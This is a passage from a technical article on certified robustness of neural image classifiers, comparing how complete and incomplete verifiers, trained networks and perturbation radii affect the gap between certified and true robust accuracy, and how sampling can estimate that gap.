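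In a real network, each neuron becomes unstable at a different radius. If a neuron's input is $z_0$ at the centre and can move by up to $gε$ in either direction, the neuron becomes unstable once $gε$ exceeds $|z_0|$. As the radius grows, more neurons become unstable, and the triangles of those already unstable get larger.

### Why the accuracy gap rises and then falls

At radius zero, the ball contains only the image. Interval, linear and LP bounds are exact, so certified and robust accuracy both equal clean accuracy and the gap between them is zero.

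At very large radii, hardly any image can be robust. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of radius 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network assigns that grey image to a single class, so only images of that class can be robust. At a radius of 1, every ball contains every possible image, so no image is robust unless the network always predicts the same class. Without that exception, robust accuracy is zero, and certified accuracy cannot exceed it, so the gap is zero again. If the verifier fails to certify even one robust image at some radius, the gap must peak between these extremes.

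The two-neuron network shows how this happens. Let the margin be $c - h_1 - h_2$, and suppose the test images differ only in $c$, which is spread evenly between 2 and 6. An image is robust if $c$ exceeds the exact maximum of $h_1 + h_2$, and a verifier certifies it if $c$ exceeds the verifier's upper bound on that maximum.

| ε | Robust | Certified by LP | Certified by intervals | LP gap (points) | Interval gap (points) |
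|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 0% | 12.5 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The interval gap peaks at ε = 1, where intervals stop certifying anything. At larger radii, the gap equals robust accuracy and falls with it, even though the error in the bound keeps growing. At ε = 1.5, the LP and intervals have the same gap because neither certifies any image, although the LP's bound is much tighter.

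The share of robust images that a verifier misses is more informative at large radii. The interval verifier misses 33% of robust images at ε = 0.5 and all of them from ε = 1 up to the radius where no robust images remain.

Considering all radii together avoids depending on a single ε. Interval and LP bounds never improve as the ball grows, a property that *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) uses to define a certified radius for each training image. The area under a plot of the accuracy gap against ε therefore equals the average true distance minus the average certified radius, by the earlier result about areas. In the example, the average true distance is 1, and the areas are 0.5 for intervals and 0.19 for the LP.

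### One network at three radii

Salman and colleagues tested a single normally trained MNIST perceptron, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at three radii, so any change in the results comes from the radius. The exact verifier, again limited to an hour per image, often ran out of time.

| Radius | Exact error | LP error | Accuracy gap of LP (points) | Robust images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
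| 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 12.9–16.3 | 15–18% |
| 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 17.0–45.3 | 33–57% |
| 0.05 | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 3.9–44.6 | 66–96% |

The exact verifier left 3% of the images undecided at a radius of 0.02, 28% at 0.03 and 41% at 0.05, so the gap is known only as a range at each radius. The gap certainly grew between 0.02 and 0.03, because the two ranges do not overlap. It was between 17 and 45 points at 0.03 and between 4 and 45 at 0.05, so it may have risen or fallen between those radii. At 0.05 the exact verifier found counterexamples for no more images than PGD did. The gap there is close to 45 points if most of the undecided images are robust, and close to 4 if most are not.

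The LP definitely missed a larger share of the robust images at each increase in radius, because the three ranges for the missed share don't overlap. It certified more than four-fifths of the robust images at a radius of 0.02, but at most about a third at 0.05.

The gap between the LP and Wong and Kolter's linear bound can be measured without exact answers, and it clearly grows and then shrinks as the radius increases. The linear bound's errors were 35.11%, 75.85% and 99.39% at radii of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, so the LP certified 8.70, 10.15 and 1.44 percentage points more of the test set. Although the gap was smallest at 0.05, the LP certified more than three times as many images there, 2.05% of the test set compared with 0.61%.

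Larger radii are also harder for newer complete verifiers. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes one for a different kind of perturbation, in which an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. With a half-hour time limit for most networks, it verified 99.8% of the cases with three changed pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five.

### Networks retrained for each radius

Most published results at several radii use a different network for each radius. The best series with exact answers comes from Tjeng and colleagues, who verified the small convolutional MNIST architecture with 4,804 ReLUs at four radii. Each network was trained with the Wong–Kolter method for the radius at which it was tested, and the exact verifier reached a definite answer for every image.

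| Radius | Clean error | PGD error | Exact error | Certified error | Accuracy gap (points) | Robust images missed | Mean unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 1.44 | 1.5% | 121 |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 6.82 | 7.6% | 116 |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 9.24 | 12.5% | 151 |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 13.51 | 26.5% | 173 |

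The gap and the missed share both rise with each increase in radius, but the radius may not be the only cause because the networks also differ. If every row used the same network, the clean error would be constant. Training for a larger radius made the classifier worse on unperturbed digits, but it also limited how loose the bounds became. The number of unstable neurons rose by only 42% while the radius quadrupled, and it fell slightly between 0.1 and 0.2. The first network also came from Wong and Kolter, while Tjeng and colleagues trained the other three with a later version of the code.

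Other retrained series behave differently. On Salman and colleagues' four Wong–Kolter perceptrons, the linear bound's gap peaked at 0.3 and fell at 0.4, where only 17% of the images were still robust, but the missed share kept rising, to 28%. The full LP's gap on the same networks was largest at the smallest radius. Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained networks also had their largest MNIST gap at 0.1. *CTBENCH* found that training at a larger radius raises propagation tightness for several methods. This can outweigh the direct effect of a larger ball.

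Using PGD in place of exact answers would exaggerate the trend, because it inflates the gap by almost 10 points at a radius of 0.4 but by only 0.27 points at 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD with one random start succeeded less often on networks trained for larger radii, even when they compared vulnerable images at the same true distance from the nearest misclassified image. Gaps measured against PGD can therefore rise with the radius partly because the attack gets worse.

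### Testing at a different radius from training

Tjeng and colleagues also kept the network trained for a radius of 0.1 fixed and varied the radius at which they computed the neuron bounds. The number of neurons they could not prove stable jumped as soon as the radius passed 0.102. It rose much more gradually for the adversarially trained perceptron and the network trained with a semidefinite bound.

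The two-neuron example suggests why Wong–Kolter training might produce such a threshold. With a bias of $b$ instead of 1, both neurons are stable up to $ε = b/2$. A network trained against the linear bound at radius 0.1 benefits from a bias of 0.2, which makes the bound exact over the whole training ball, but a larger bias wouldn't tighten it further. If training leaves many neurons barely stable at that radius, a slightly larger ball makes many of them unstable at once. The experiment counted neurons and did not measure certified accuracy beyond 0.1, so how quickly the accuracy gap grows there is unknown.

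Training at a larger radius than the test radius is common and often deliberate. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) trained its MNIST networks at 0.2 for tests at 0.1, and at 0.4 for tests at 0.3, to reduce overfitting. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned the ratio of training radius to test radius. For plain interval training, larger ratios gave higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet at 1/255. The ratio also strongly affected the balance between clean and certified accuracy for SABR, which trains on small boxes.

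Whether the extra tightness is worthwhile depends on the test radius. In the experiment described earlier, Mao and colleagues trained one small CIFAR-10 architecture at many radii. At radii of 0.005 and below, methods that produced tighter interval bounds had lower certified accuracy. At 0.01 and above, they had higher certified accuracy. Of the standard CIFAR-10 radii, 2/255 (about 0.008) falls between these two ranges and 8/255 (about 0.031) falls in the upper one.

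This may also be why newer training methods have helped mainly at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues tuned old and new methods with the same search procedure and compared their best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP produced combinations that no other method beat. At 8/255, plain interval training and CROWN-IBP also produced such combinations, and the differences between methods were modest. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. A result at 2/255 is therefore a poor guide to how a training method or a cheap certificate will perform at 8/255.

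### What a single radius hides

*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) measures each image's critical ε, the largest radius at which the network provably classifies the image correctly. Unlike robust accuracy at one radius, critical ε shows how far the robust images are from being misclassified and how close the others came to being robust. The measurements used a complete verifier and a form of binary search over 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, with a limit of one hour per query.

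One study started with 12 ordinarily trained MNIST perceptrons and considered, for each network, only the images it classified correctly. At a radius of 0.012, the network `net` was robust on 100% of its training images and `relu_4_1024` on 93%. At 0.04, the order reversed, with 49% for `net` and 66% for `relu_4_1024`. Which of the two is more robust therefore depends on the radius, and a benchmark at only one radius would hide this.

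The networks also differed in which images they classified most robustly. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two networks put the images in the same order of robustness. The correlation between net and relu_4_1024 was only 0.18 on training images and 0.13 on test images. The average across all pairs of networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This is limited evidence because a test on about 100 images can miss moderate departures from that distribution. When Bosman and colleagues repeated the test with 400 images on five of the networks, it rejected the log-normal distribution. They attribute the rejection to the test's being too strict for large samples of rounded values, since the curves looked very similar.

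Even as an approximation, such a distribution shows how strongly the accuracy gap depends on the chosen radius. Let $F(ε)$ be the share of correctly classified images with a critical radius of at most ε. If a verifier certifies a fixed fraction ρ of every image's true distance, its gap at radius ε is

$$F(ε/\rho) - F(ε).$$

For a log-normal distribution, this difference is largest at $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the median critical radius. One of the 12 networks, relu_9_200, had a mean critical radius of 0.072 on training images, with a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal curve with this mean and standard deviation has a median of about 0.064. Suppose a verifier always certifies half the true distance, which roughly matches the results for very small networks with ordinary training.

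| Radius | Robust | Certified | Accuracy gap (points) | Robust images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 100% | 98% | 2 | 2% |
| 0.045 | 76% | 24% | 52 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 10% | 0.4% | 10 | 96% |

The verifier is equally loose in all three rows, with a radius ratio of 0.5 for every image, yet the gap ranges from 2 to 52 points. Real radius ratios vary between images, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show that the gap may be small only because the test radius is far below or far above the typical distance to a misclassified image.

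Measuring the full distribution requires many more exact answers than measuring robust accuracy at one radius, and Bosman and colleagues could not measure the distribution reliably for harder networks. Their queries timed out most often at radii close to an image's critical radius, where it is hard either to prove robustness or to find a counterexample. On one small MNIST perceptron, timeouts or memory failures left the critical radius uncertain for 5% of the test images after ordinary training and for 31% to 35% after adversarial training. On a CIFAR-10 perceptron adversarially trained with PGD, the verifier could not answer any query at any radius for 62% of the images.

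## What the measured gaps imply for larger networks

For most larger networks, only a certified accuracy and an attack accuracy are known, not the exact value between them. The seven-layer convolutional network that most certified-training papers use has over 10 million parameters, compared with about 200,000 for the 400-neuron perceptron described at the start. Readers of results for such networks may infer that a certified input is robust, that an uncertified one is fragile, that more certificates mean a more robust network, or that gaps measured on small networks can correct the figures for large ones. These inferences depend on different premises.

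### A certificate means that the input is robust

This inference requires a sound verifier but not a tight one, and it holds for networks of any size. An interval certificate for a network with 100 million parameters is as valid as one for a network with 400 neurons, although certificates are likely to be much rarer for the larger network.

Soundness can fail through bugs or, as described earlier, rounding error. Bugs are harder to notice on large networks because there is usually no exact answer to check against. The verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but a tool that guessed "robust" without proof would still gain points on average if fewer than one in 16 of its guesses were wrong. It would also lose points only if someone found a counterexample. The SoundnessBench benchmark therefore contains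 problems with built-in counterexamples that attacks such as PGD have difficulty finding, so it is likely to catch tools that report robustness merely because their attack failed.

Some competition tools also give answers that aren't proofs. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Another tool, NNV, has an optional method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Neither kind of answer should count towards certified accuracy.

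### A missing certificate means that the input is fragile

Here tightness does matter. If $A$ is clean accuracy, $R$ robust accuracy and $C$ certified accuracy, the share of robust images among those that the network classifies correctly but the verifier can't certify is

$$\frac{R - C}{A - C}.$$

The inference is reasonable only if this share is close to zero. Without an exact value for $R$, attack accuracy gives an upper limit on the share.

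*CTBENCH* reports the necessary figures for seven-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Training | Clean | Attack | Certified | Correct but uncertified (points) | Broken by attack (points) | Undecided (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 11.50 | 11.39 | 0.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 14.41 | 11.13 | 3.28 |
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 88.7 | 16.26 | about 72.4 |

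Among correctly classified images without a certificate, attacks found counterexamples for 99% on the interval-trained network, at least 77% on the MTL-IBP network, and only 18% on the adversarially trained network. A missing certificate is therefore strong evidence of fragility for the interval-trained network. For the adversarially trained network, the other 82% of these images may or may not be robust.

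These certificates come from a complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column counts images for which the verifier ran out of time and the attack also failed, so it doesn't measure how loose an incomplete verifier's bounds are. A fast incomplete verifier would leave more images undecided.

The zero for PGD training also rests on only the ten images mentioned earlier. If the verifier could certify a share $p$ of all images, the chance of ten failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{10}$, which is still 5% at $p = 0.26$. Ten images can't rule out a certified accuracy of 20% or more. De Palma's result on 500 images is better evidence that the figure is low at this radius. On TinyImageNet, however, *CTBENCH* again reports about 0% from ten images, while De Palma certified 17.4%. At a true rate of 17.4%, ten failures in a row would still happen 15% of the time.

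Failure to certify an image is much weaker evidence that the image is not robust when the verifier uses little compute, but how much weaker depends on how the network was trained. When interval bounds fail to certify an image that the interval-trained network classifies correctly, the image is robust about 13% of the time. For the MTL-IBP network, the figure is at least 82%. The architecture, dataset, radius and verifier are the same in both cases.

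Agreement between complete verifiers also does not show that the remaining images are fragile. *CTBENCH* compared MN-BaB with a second branch-and-bound verifier, OVAL, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Both certified 6,436 images, and only 15 others were certified by just one verifier. Mao and colleagues expected this agreement because both tools work on the same principles. If so, they probably also run out of time on the same images, including robust ones.

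### What a different exact method finds

A method that works differently can show how many of the undecided images are robust. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, developed such a method for networks on which branch-and-bound stalls. Their verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds. If the image is still undecided, it proceeds through the network layer by layer:

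1. For each neuron, it solves the LP with a triangle for every unstable ReLU in the layers before.
2. It uses the LP's solution to score how much the neuron's bound could improve if each of those ReLUs were exact. The score never underestimates the real improvement, so a ReLU with a low score can safely keep its triangle.
3. It gives binary variables to the ReLUs with the highest scores and solves the resulting small mixed-integer program, which is called a partial MILP.
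4. It passes the tighter intervals on to the next layer, and finally bounds the margin in the same way.

On the fully connected networks, each program encodes about 48 ReLUs exactly when bounding the second layer and only a few when bounding the last hidden layers. Most ReLUs remain relaxed, so the method is incomplete and may leave robust images undecided.

The table gives results for the first 100 test images. The certified shares follow from the reported upper limits and undecided shares.

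| Network and radius | ReLUs | Upper limit from attacks | Certified by α,β-CROWN in 2,000 s | Certified by Hybrid MILP | Undecided by Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100, 0.026 | 500 | 90% | 40% | 77% | 13% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100, 0.026 | 800 | 86% | 28% | 71% | 15% |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200, 0.015 | 1,000 | 96% | 50% | 88% | 8% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200, 0.015 | 1,600 | 91% | 37% | 83% | 8% |
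| MNIST, 6 layers of 500, 0.035 | 3,000 | 94% | 44% | 84% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional (CNN-B-Adv), 2/255 | 16,634 | 62% | 42% | 51% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 residual, 8/255 | 107,496 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

CNN-B-Adv is an adversarially trained network with 2 million parameters. With a limit of 2,000 seconds per image, the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN left 20 of the 100 images undecided, and at least 9 of those 20 are robust. Raising the limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds increased the number of images it certified only from 40 to 42. Hybrid MILP certified 51 and took 417 seconds per image on average. On the five MNIST networks, at least 74% of the images that α,β-CROWN left undecided are robust.

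The inference fails even more often for a verifier that uses little compute. DeepPoly certified only 16% of the first 1,000 images on what appears to be the same MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. If those 1,000 images resemble the first 100, nearly three quarters of the correctly classified images that DeepPoly can't certify are robust.

### More certificates mean a more robust network

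If a verifier misses a share $m$ of a network's robust images, then $C = R(1 - m)$. Network A is therefore more robust than network B when

$$\frac{C_A}{1 - m_A} > \frac{C_B}{1 - m_B}.$$

Ranking networks by certified accuracy is reliable if the verifier misses the same share of robust inputs on each network. On the *CTBENCH* networks, the share that interval bounds miss ranges from about 3% to 99%, and the ranking is reversed, as described earlier. Comparing certified accuracy favours networks whose training suits the verifier.

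Certified accuracy can even change when robustness does not. A competition benchmark called ReluSplitter takes a network and generates another that computes the same function but is harder to verify, by making stable neurons unstable. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose that a neuron's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, so its output is also $z$. The expression

$$2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z)$$

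equals $z$ as well, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. With triangles in their place, the expression can take any value from 1.5 to 2.5 when $z = 2$. A network that uses this expression has exactly the same robust accuracy as the original but may receive fewer certificates.

Attack results make some rankings certain. If A's certified accuracy is higher than B's attack accuracy, A is more robust on that test set. At 2/255, complete verification and attacks place the six certified-trained networks in *CTBENCH* in these ranges:

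| Training | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99–56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11–57.28% |
| TAPS | 61.27–62.62% |
| SABR | 63.61–65.56% |
| STAPS | 64.21–66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41–67.69% |

The first three ranges don't overlap with each other or with the last three, so that part of the ranking is certain. The last three networks could be in any order. The PGD-trained network, with a range of about 0% to 72.41%, could be the most or the least robust of all.

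At 8/255, the ranges are narrow but almost identical. Every method except CROWN-IBP falls between 35.11% and 36.11%, and all five ranges overlap. Retraining a method with another random seed typically changes its certified accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the order might change anyway. For the PGD-trained network, attack accuracy is more informative than the certificate at this radius. It is 35.93%, so the network can be at most 0.52 points more robust than the MTL-IBP network, whose certified accuracy is 35.41%.

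In the competition report, Ladner and colleagues also list results for standard and wide versions of the seven-layer network, again with 1,000 seconds per image. At 8/255, robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83% for the standard network and between 34.60% and 35.92% for the wide one. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the ranges are 27.81–30.17% and 28.35–32.36%. The two networks' ranges overlap in both cases, as they did at 2/255, so even complete verification by the winning tool can't establish which width is more robust.

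A tighter incomplete verifier reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Kaulen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 using settings from earlier papers, then verified them with full CROWN.

| Training | Certified by CROWN | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% |

CROWN misses at most 27% of the robust images on this MTL-IBP network. The CROWN-IBP bound, which takes less compute, missed at least 64% on the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH*, which used different settings. But CROWN ranks networks trained with IBP and CROWN-IBP above those trained with MTL-IBP and SABR, even though complete verification put MTL-IBP and SABR well ahead in *CTBENCH*.

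### Cheap certificates as a selection tool

Incomplete verifiers can still help choose between networks that share a training method. Kaulen and colleagues used them to tune training, trying 300 settings for each method and benchmark. They scored each network on clean accuracy and on the share of test images that intervals, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify. They kept the networks that no other network beat on both scores, removed near-duplicates, and ran complete verification only on the networks that remained.

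They then checked whether the incomplete and complete certificates ranked the finalists in the same order. The table gives the rank correlations, where −1 would mean opposite orders.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

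The average correlation is 0.76. The last entry for TinyImageNet compares two networks, so it could only have been 1 or −1. The 0.33 for MTL-IBP comes from ten networks and could easily be chance. At 8/255, the ranking from incomplete verification was almost always right, probably because complete verification adds fewer certificates at that radius.

Fast certificates are much safer for tuning one training method than for deciding which method is best. For the six *CTBENCH* networks at 2/255, the rank correlation between CROWN-IBP certificates and complete ones is −0.94, which means CROWN-IBP puts the networks in nearly the reverse order.

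The correlations also cover only the finalists. The search would have dropped a robust network that CROWN certifies poorly before complete verification, and at 2/255 it excluded any network whose certified accuracy under incomplete verification was below 40%. It still found good networks. Its best MTL-IBP network for TinyImageNet had 30.67% certified accuracy under complete verification and 39.75% clean accuracy, compared with 27.73% and 35.97% in *CTBENCH*. Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as earlier researchers had, and their further experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that this inflates results.

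On CIFAR-10, reducing the complete verifier's time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 lowered the certified accuracies but hardly changed the comparison between networks. Most of the best networks stayed the same. At 2/255, the shorter limit cut the total verification time for the MTL-IBP finalists from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### A gap measured on small networks can correct the figure for a large one

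Suppose a verifier misses 6% of robust images on a small network and certifies 34% of images on a large one. Dividing 34% by 0.94 gives an estimated robust accuracy of 36%. This calculation assumes that training method, radius and size have the same effect on both networks, or that one can adjust for the differences. It also assumes that the networks on which exact solvers can finish are typical.

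A gap measured on one network can be far too small for a network trained differently, even when everything else is equal. In *CTBENCH*, interval bounds fail to certify 3.2% of the robust images on the interval-trained network. On the MTL-IBP network, they certify 0.62% of the images. If they missed the same share of robust images there, the network's robust accuracy would be 0.64%, but it is at least 64.41%.

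The same kind of adjustment also fails when both networks are adversarially trained. The small perceptron with exact answers had a missed share of 6.3%. On CNN-B-Adv, α,β-CROWN certified 34 of the 100 images within ten seconds. Correcting for the perceptron's missed share gives an estimate of 36 robust images, but Hybrid MILP proved that at least 51 are robust. α,β-CROWN is stronger than the verifier used on the perceptron, so the correction should, if anything, have been too large. The two networks also differ in dataset, architecture and radius, and nobody has measured how to adjust for all of these at once.

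The missed share can change greatly with radius. In the MNIST series with exact answers, where each network was retrained for its radius, it was 1.5% at 0.1 and 26.5% at 0.4. Adjusting for size is also hard, because gaps tend to grow with depth and width by amounts that depend on training. The number of neurons is a poor measure of difficulty. In Liao and colleagues' table, α,β-CROWN left half the images undecided on a network with 500 ReLUs and none on one with 107,496. The larger network had Wong–Kolter training, which made it easy to verify.

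The last premise, that measured networks are typical, fails for linear and LP bounds because networks with exact answers tend to have smaller gaps. An exact solver finishes more easily when few neurons are unstable, which also makes these bounds tighter. For example, if the missed share is 5% on five networks and 50% on five others, the true average is 27.5%. If the solver finishes on all five networks at 5% but only one at 50%, the measured average is 12.5%.

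Interval bounds are different because cancellation can loosen them even when few neurons are unstable, as on the MTL-IBP network. Networks that can be solved exactly can therefore still have large interval gaps, so the direction of the bias is less clear.

Competition results for large image classifiers are selective in the opposite way. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, but their proposers removed images that CROWN could certify. They kept only a small proportion of images with known counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the CIFAR-100 benchmark. The vision transformer benchmark leaves out easily certified images and those for which PGD finds a counterexample. The share of problems a tool solves on these benchmarks is useful for comparing tools on hard cases, but it is a poor guide to robust accuracy or to how often a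 fast verifier fails on ordinary images.

The largest image classifier in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Its benchmark has 18 problems, some of which let only a single pixel change. A valid proof for one pixel does not cover the case where all 150,528 input values can change at once.

### Estimating the gap by sampling

It is more reliable to measure the gap on the large network itself, using exact checks on a random sample of images. Sampling saves time, since complete verification of Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took an average of 47 seconds per image, or about 131 hours for a test set of 10,000.

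Suppose that a network classifies 1,000 inputs correctly and a cheap verifier certifies 600. Those 600 need no further checking. A complete verifier then checks a random 100 of the other 400 and finds that 70 are robust. If the same proportion holds for all 400, then 280 of them are robust, and the estimate for the 1,000 inputs is

$$\hat{R} = 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 88\%.$$

Only the uncertified part is uncertain, so the usual 95% margin of error for a proportion shrinks by a factor of 0.4:

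$$1.96 \times 0.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} = 3.6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Robust accuracy among the 1,000 inputs is therefore about 88%, plus or minus 3.6 points. The formula treats the 400 inputs as a very large pool, but the sample includes a quarter of them, and correcting for this reduces the margin to 3.1 points. The estimated accuracy gap is 28 points, and the incomplete verifier fails to certify about 32% of the robust inputs. These percentages cover only correctly classified inputs, so if clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy on the whole test set is about 79%.

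Running an attack first makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the attack finds counterexamples for 100 of the 400 uncertified inputs, leaving 300 undecided. A random sample of 100 of those should include about 93 robust inputs. The estimate is still 88%, but the margin of error falls to 1.5 points because fewer inputs are undecided and nearly all of them are robust.

The sample has to be random, and everyone who uses it should keep the images on which the solver fails, because replacing them with images it can solve would favour easy cases. Small samples also leave considerable uncertainty. Even if Liao and colleagues' first 100 images were a random sample, the 11% left undecided on CNN-B-Adv would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

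Timeouts widen the estimate in a way that more sampling can't fix. Return to the original sample of 100 and suppose that the solver proves 55 inputs robust, finds counterexamples for 20 and runs out of time on 25. The number of robust inputs in the sample is then between 55 and 80, so the estimate becomes a range:

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 82\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 92\%.$$

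Adding the sampling error at each end widens the range to about 78–95%. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but it would not narrow the range from 82% to 92%. The width of that range, ten points, is the uncertified share multiplied by the timeout rate (0.4 × 0.25). Only a better solver, a longer time limit or a stronger attack can reduce it.

For CNN-B-Adv, the proofs and attacks bound robust accuracy between 51% and 62% on the 100 images. Sampling error extends this to roughly 41–72% for the full test set, which is wide but still informative. On De Palma's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, verifying a sample of images would hardly help, because the complete verifier certified almost nothing.
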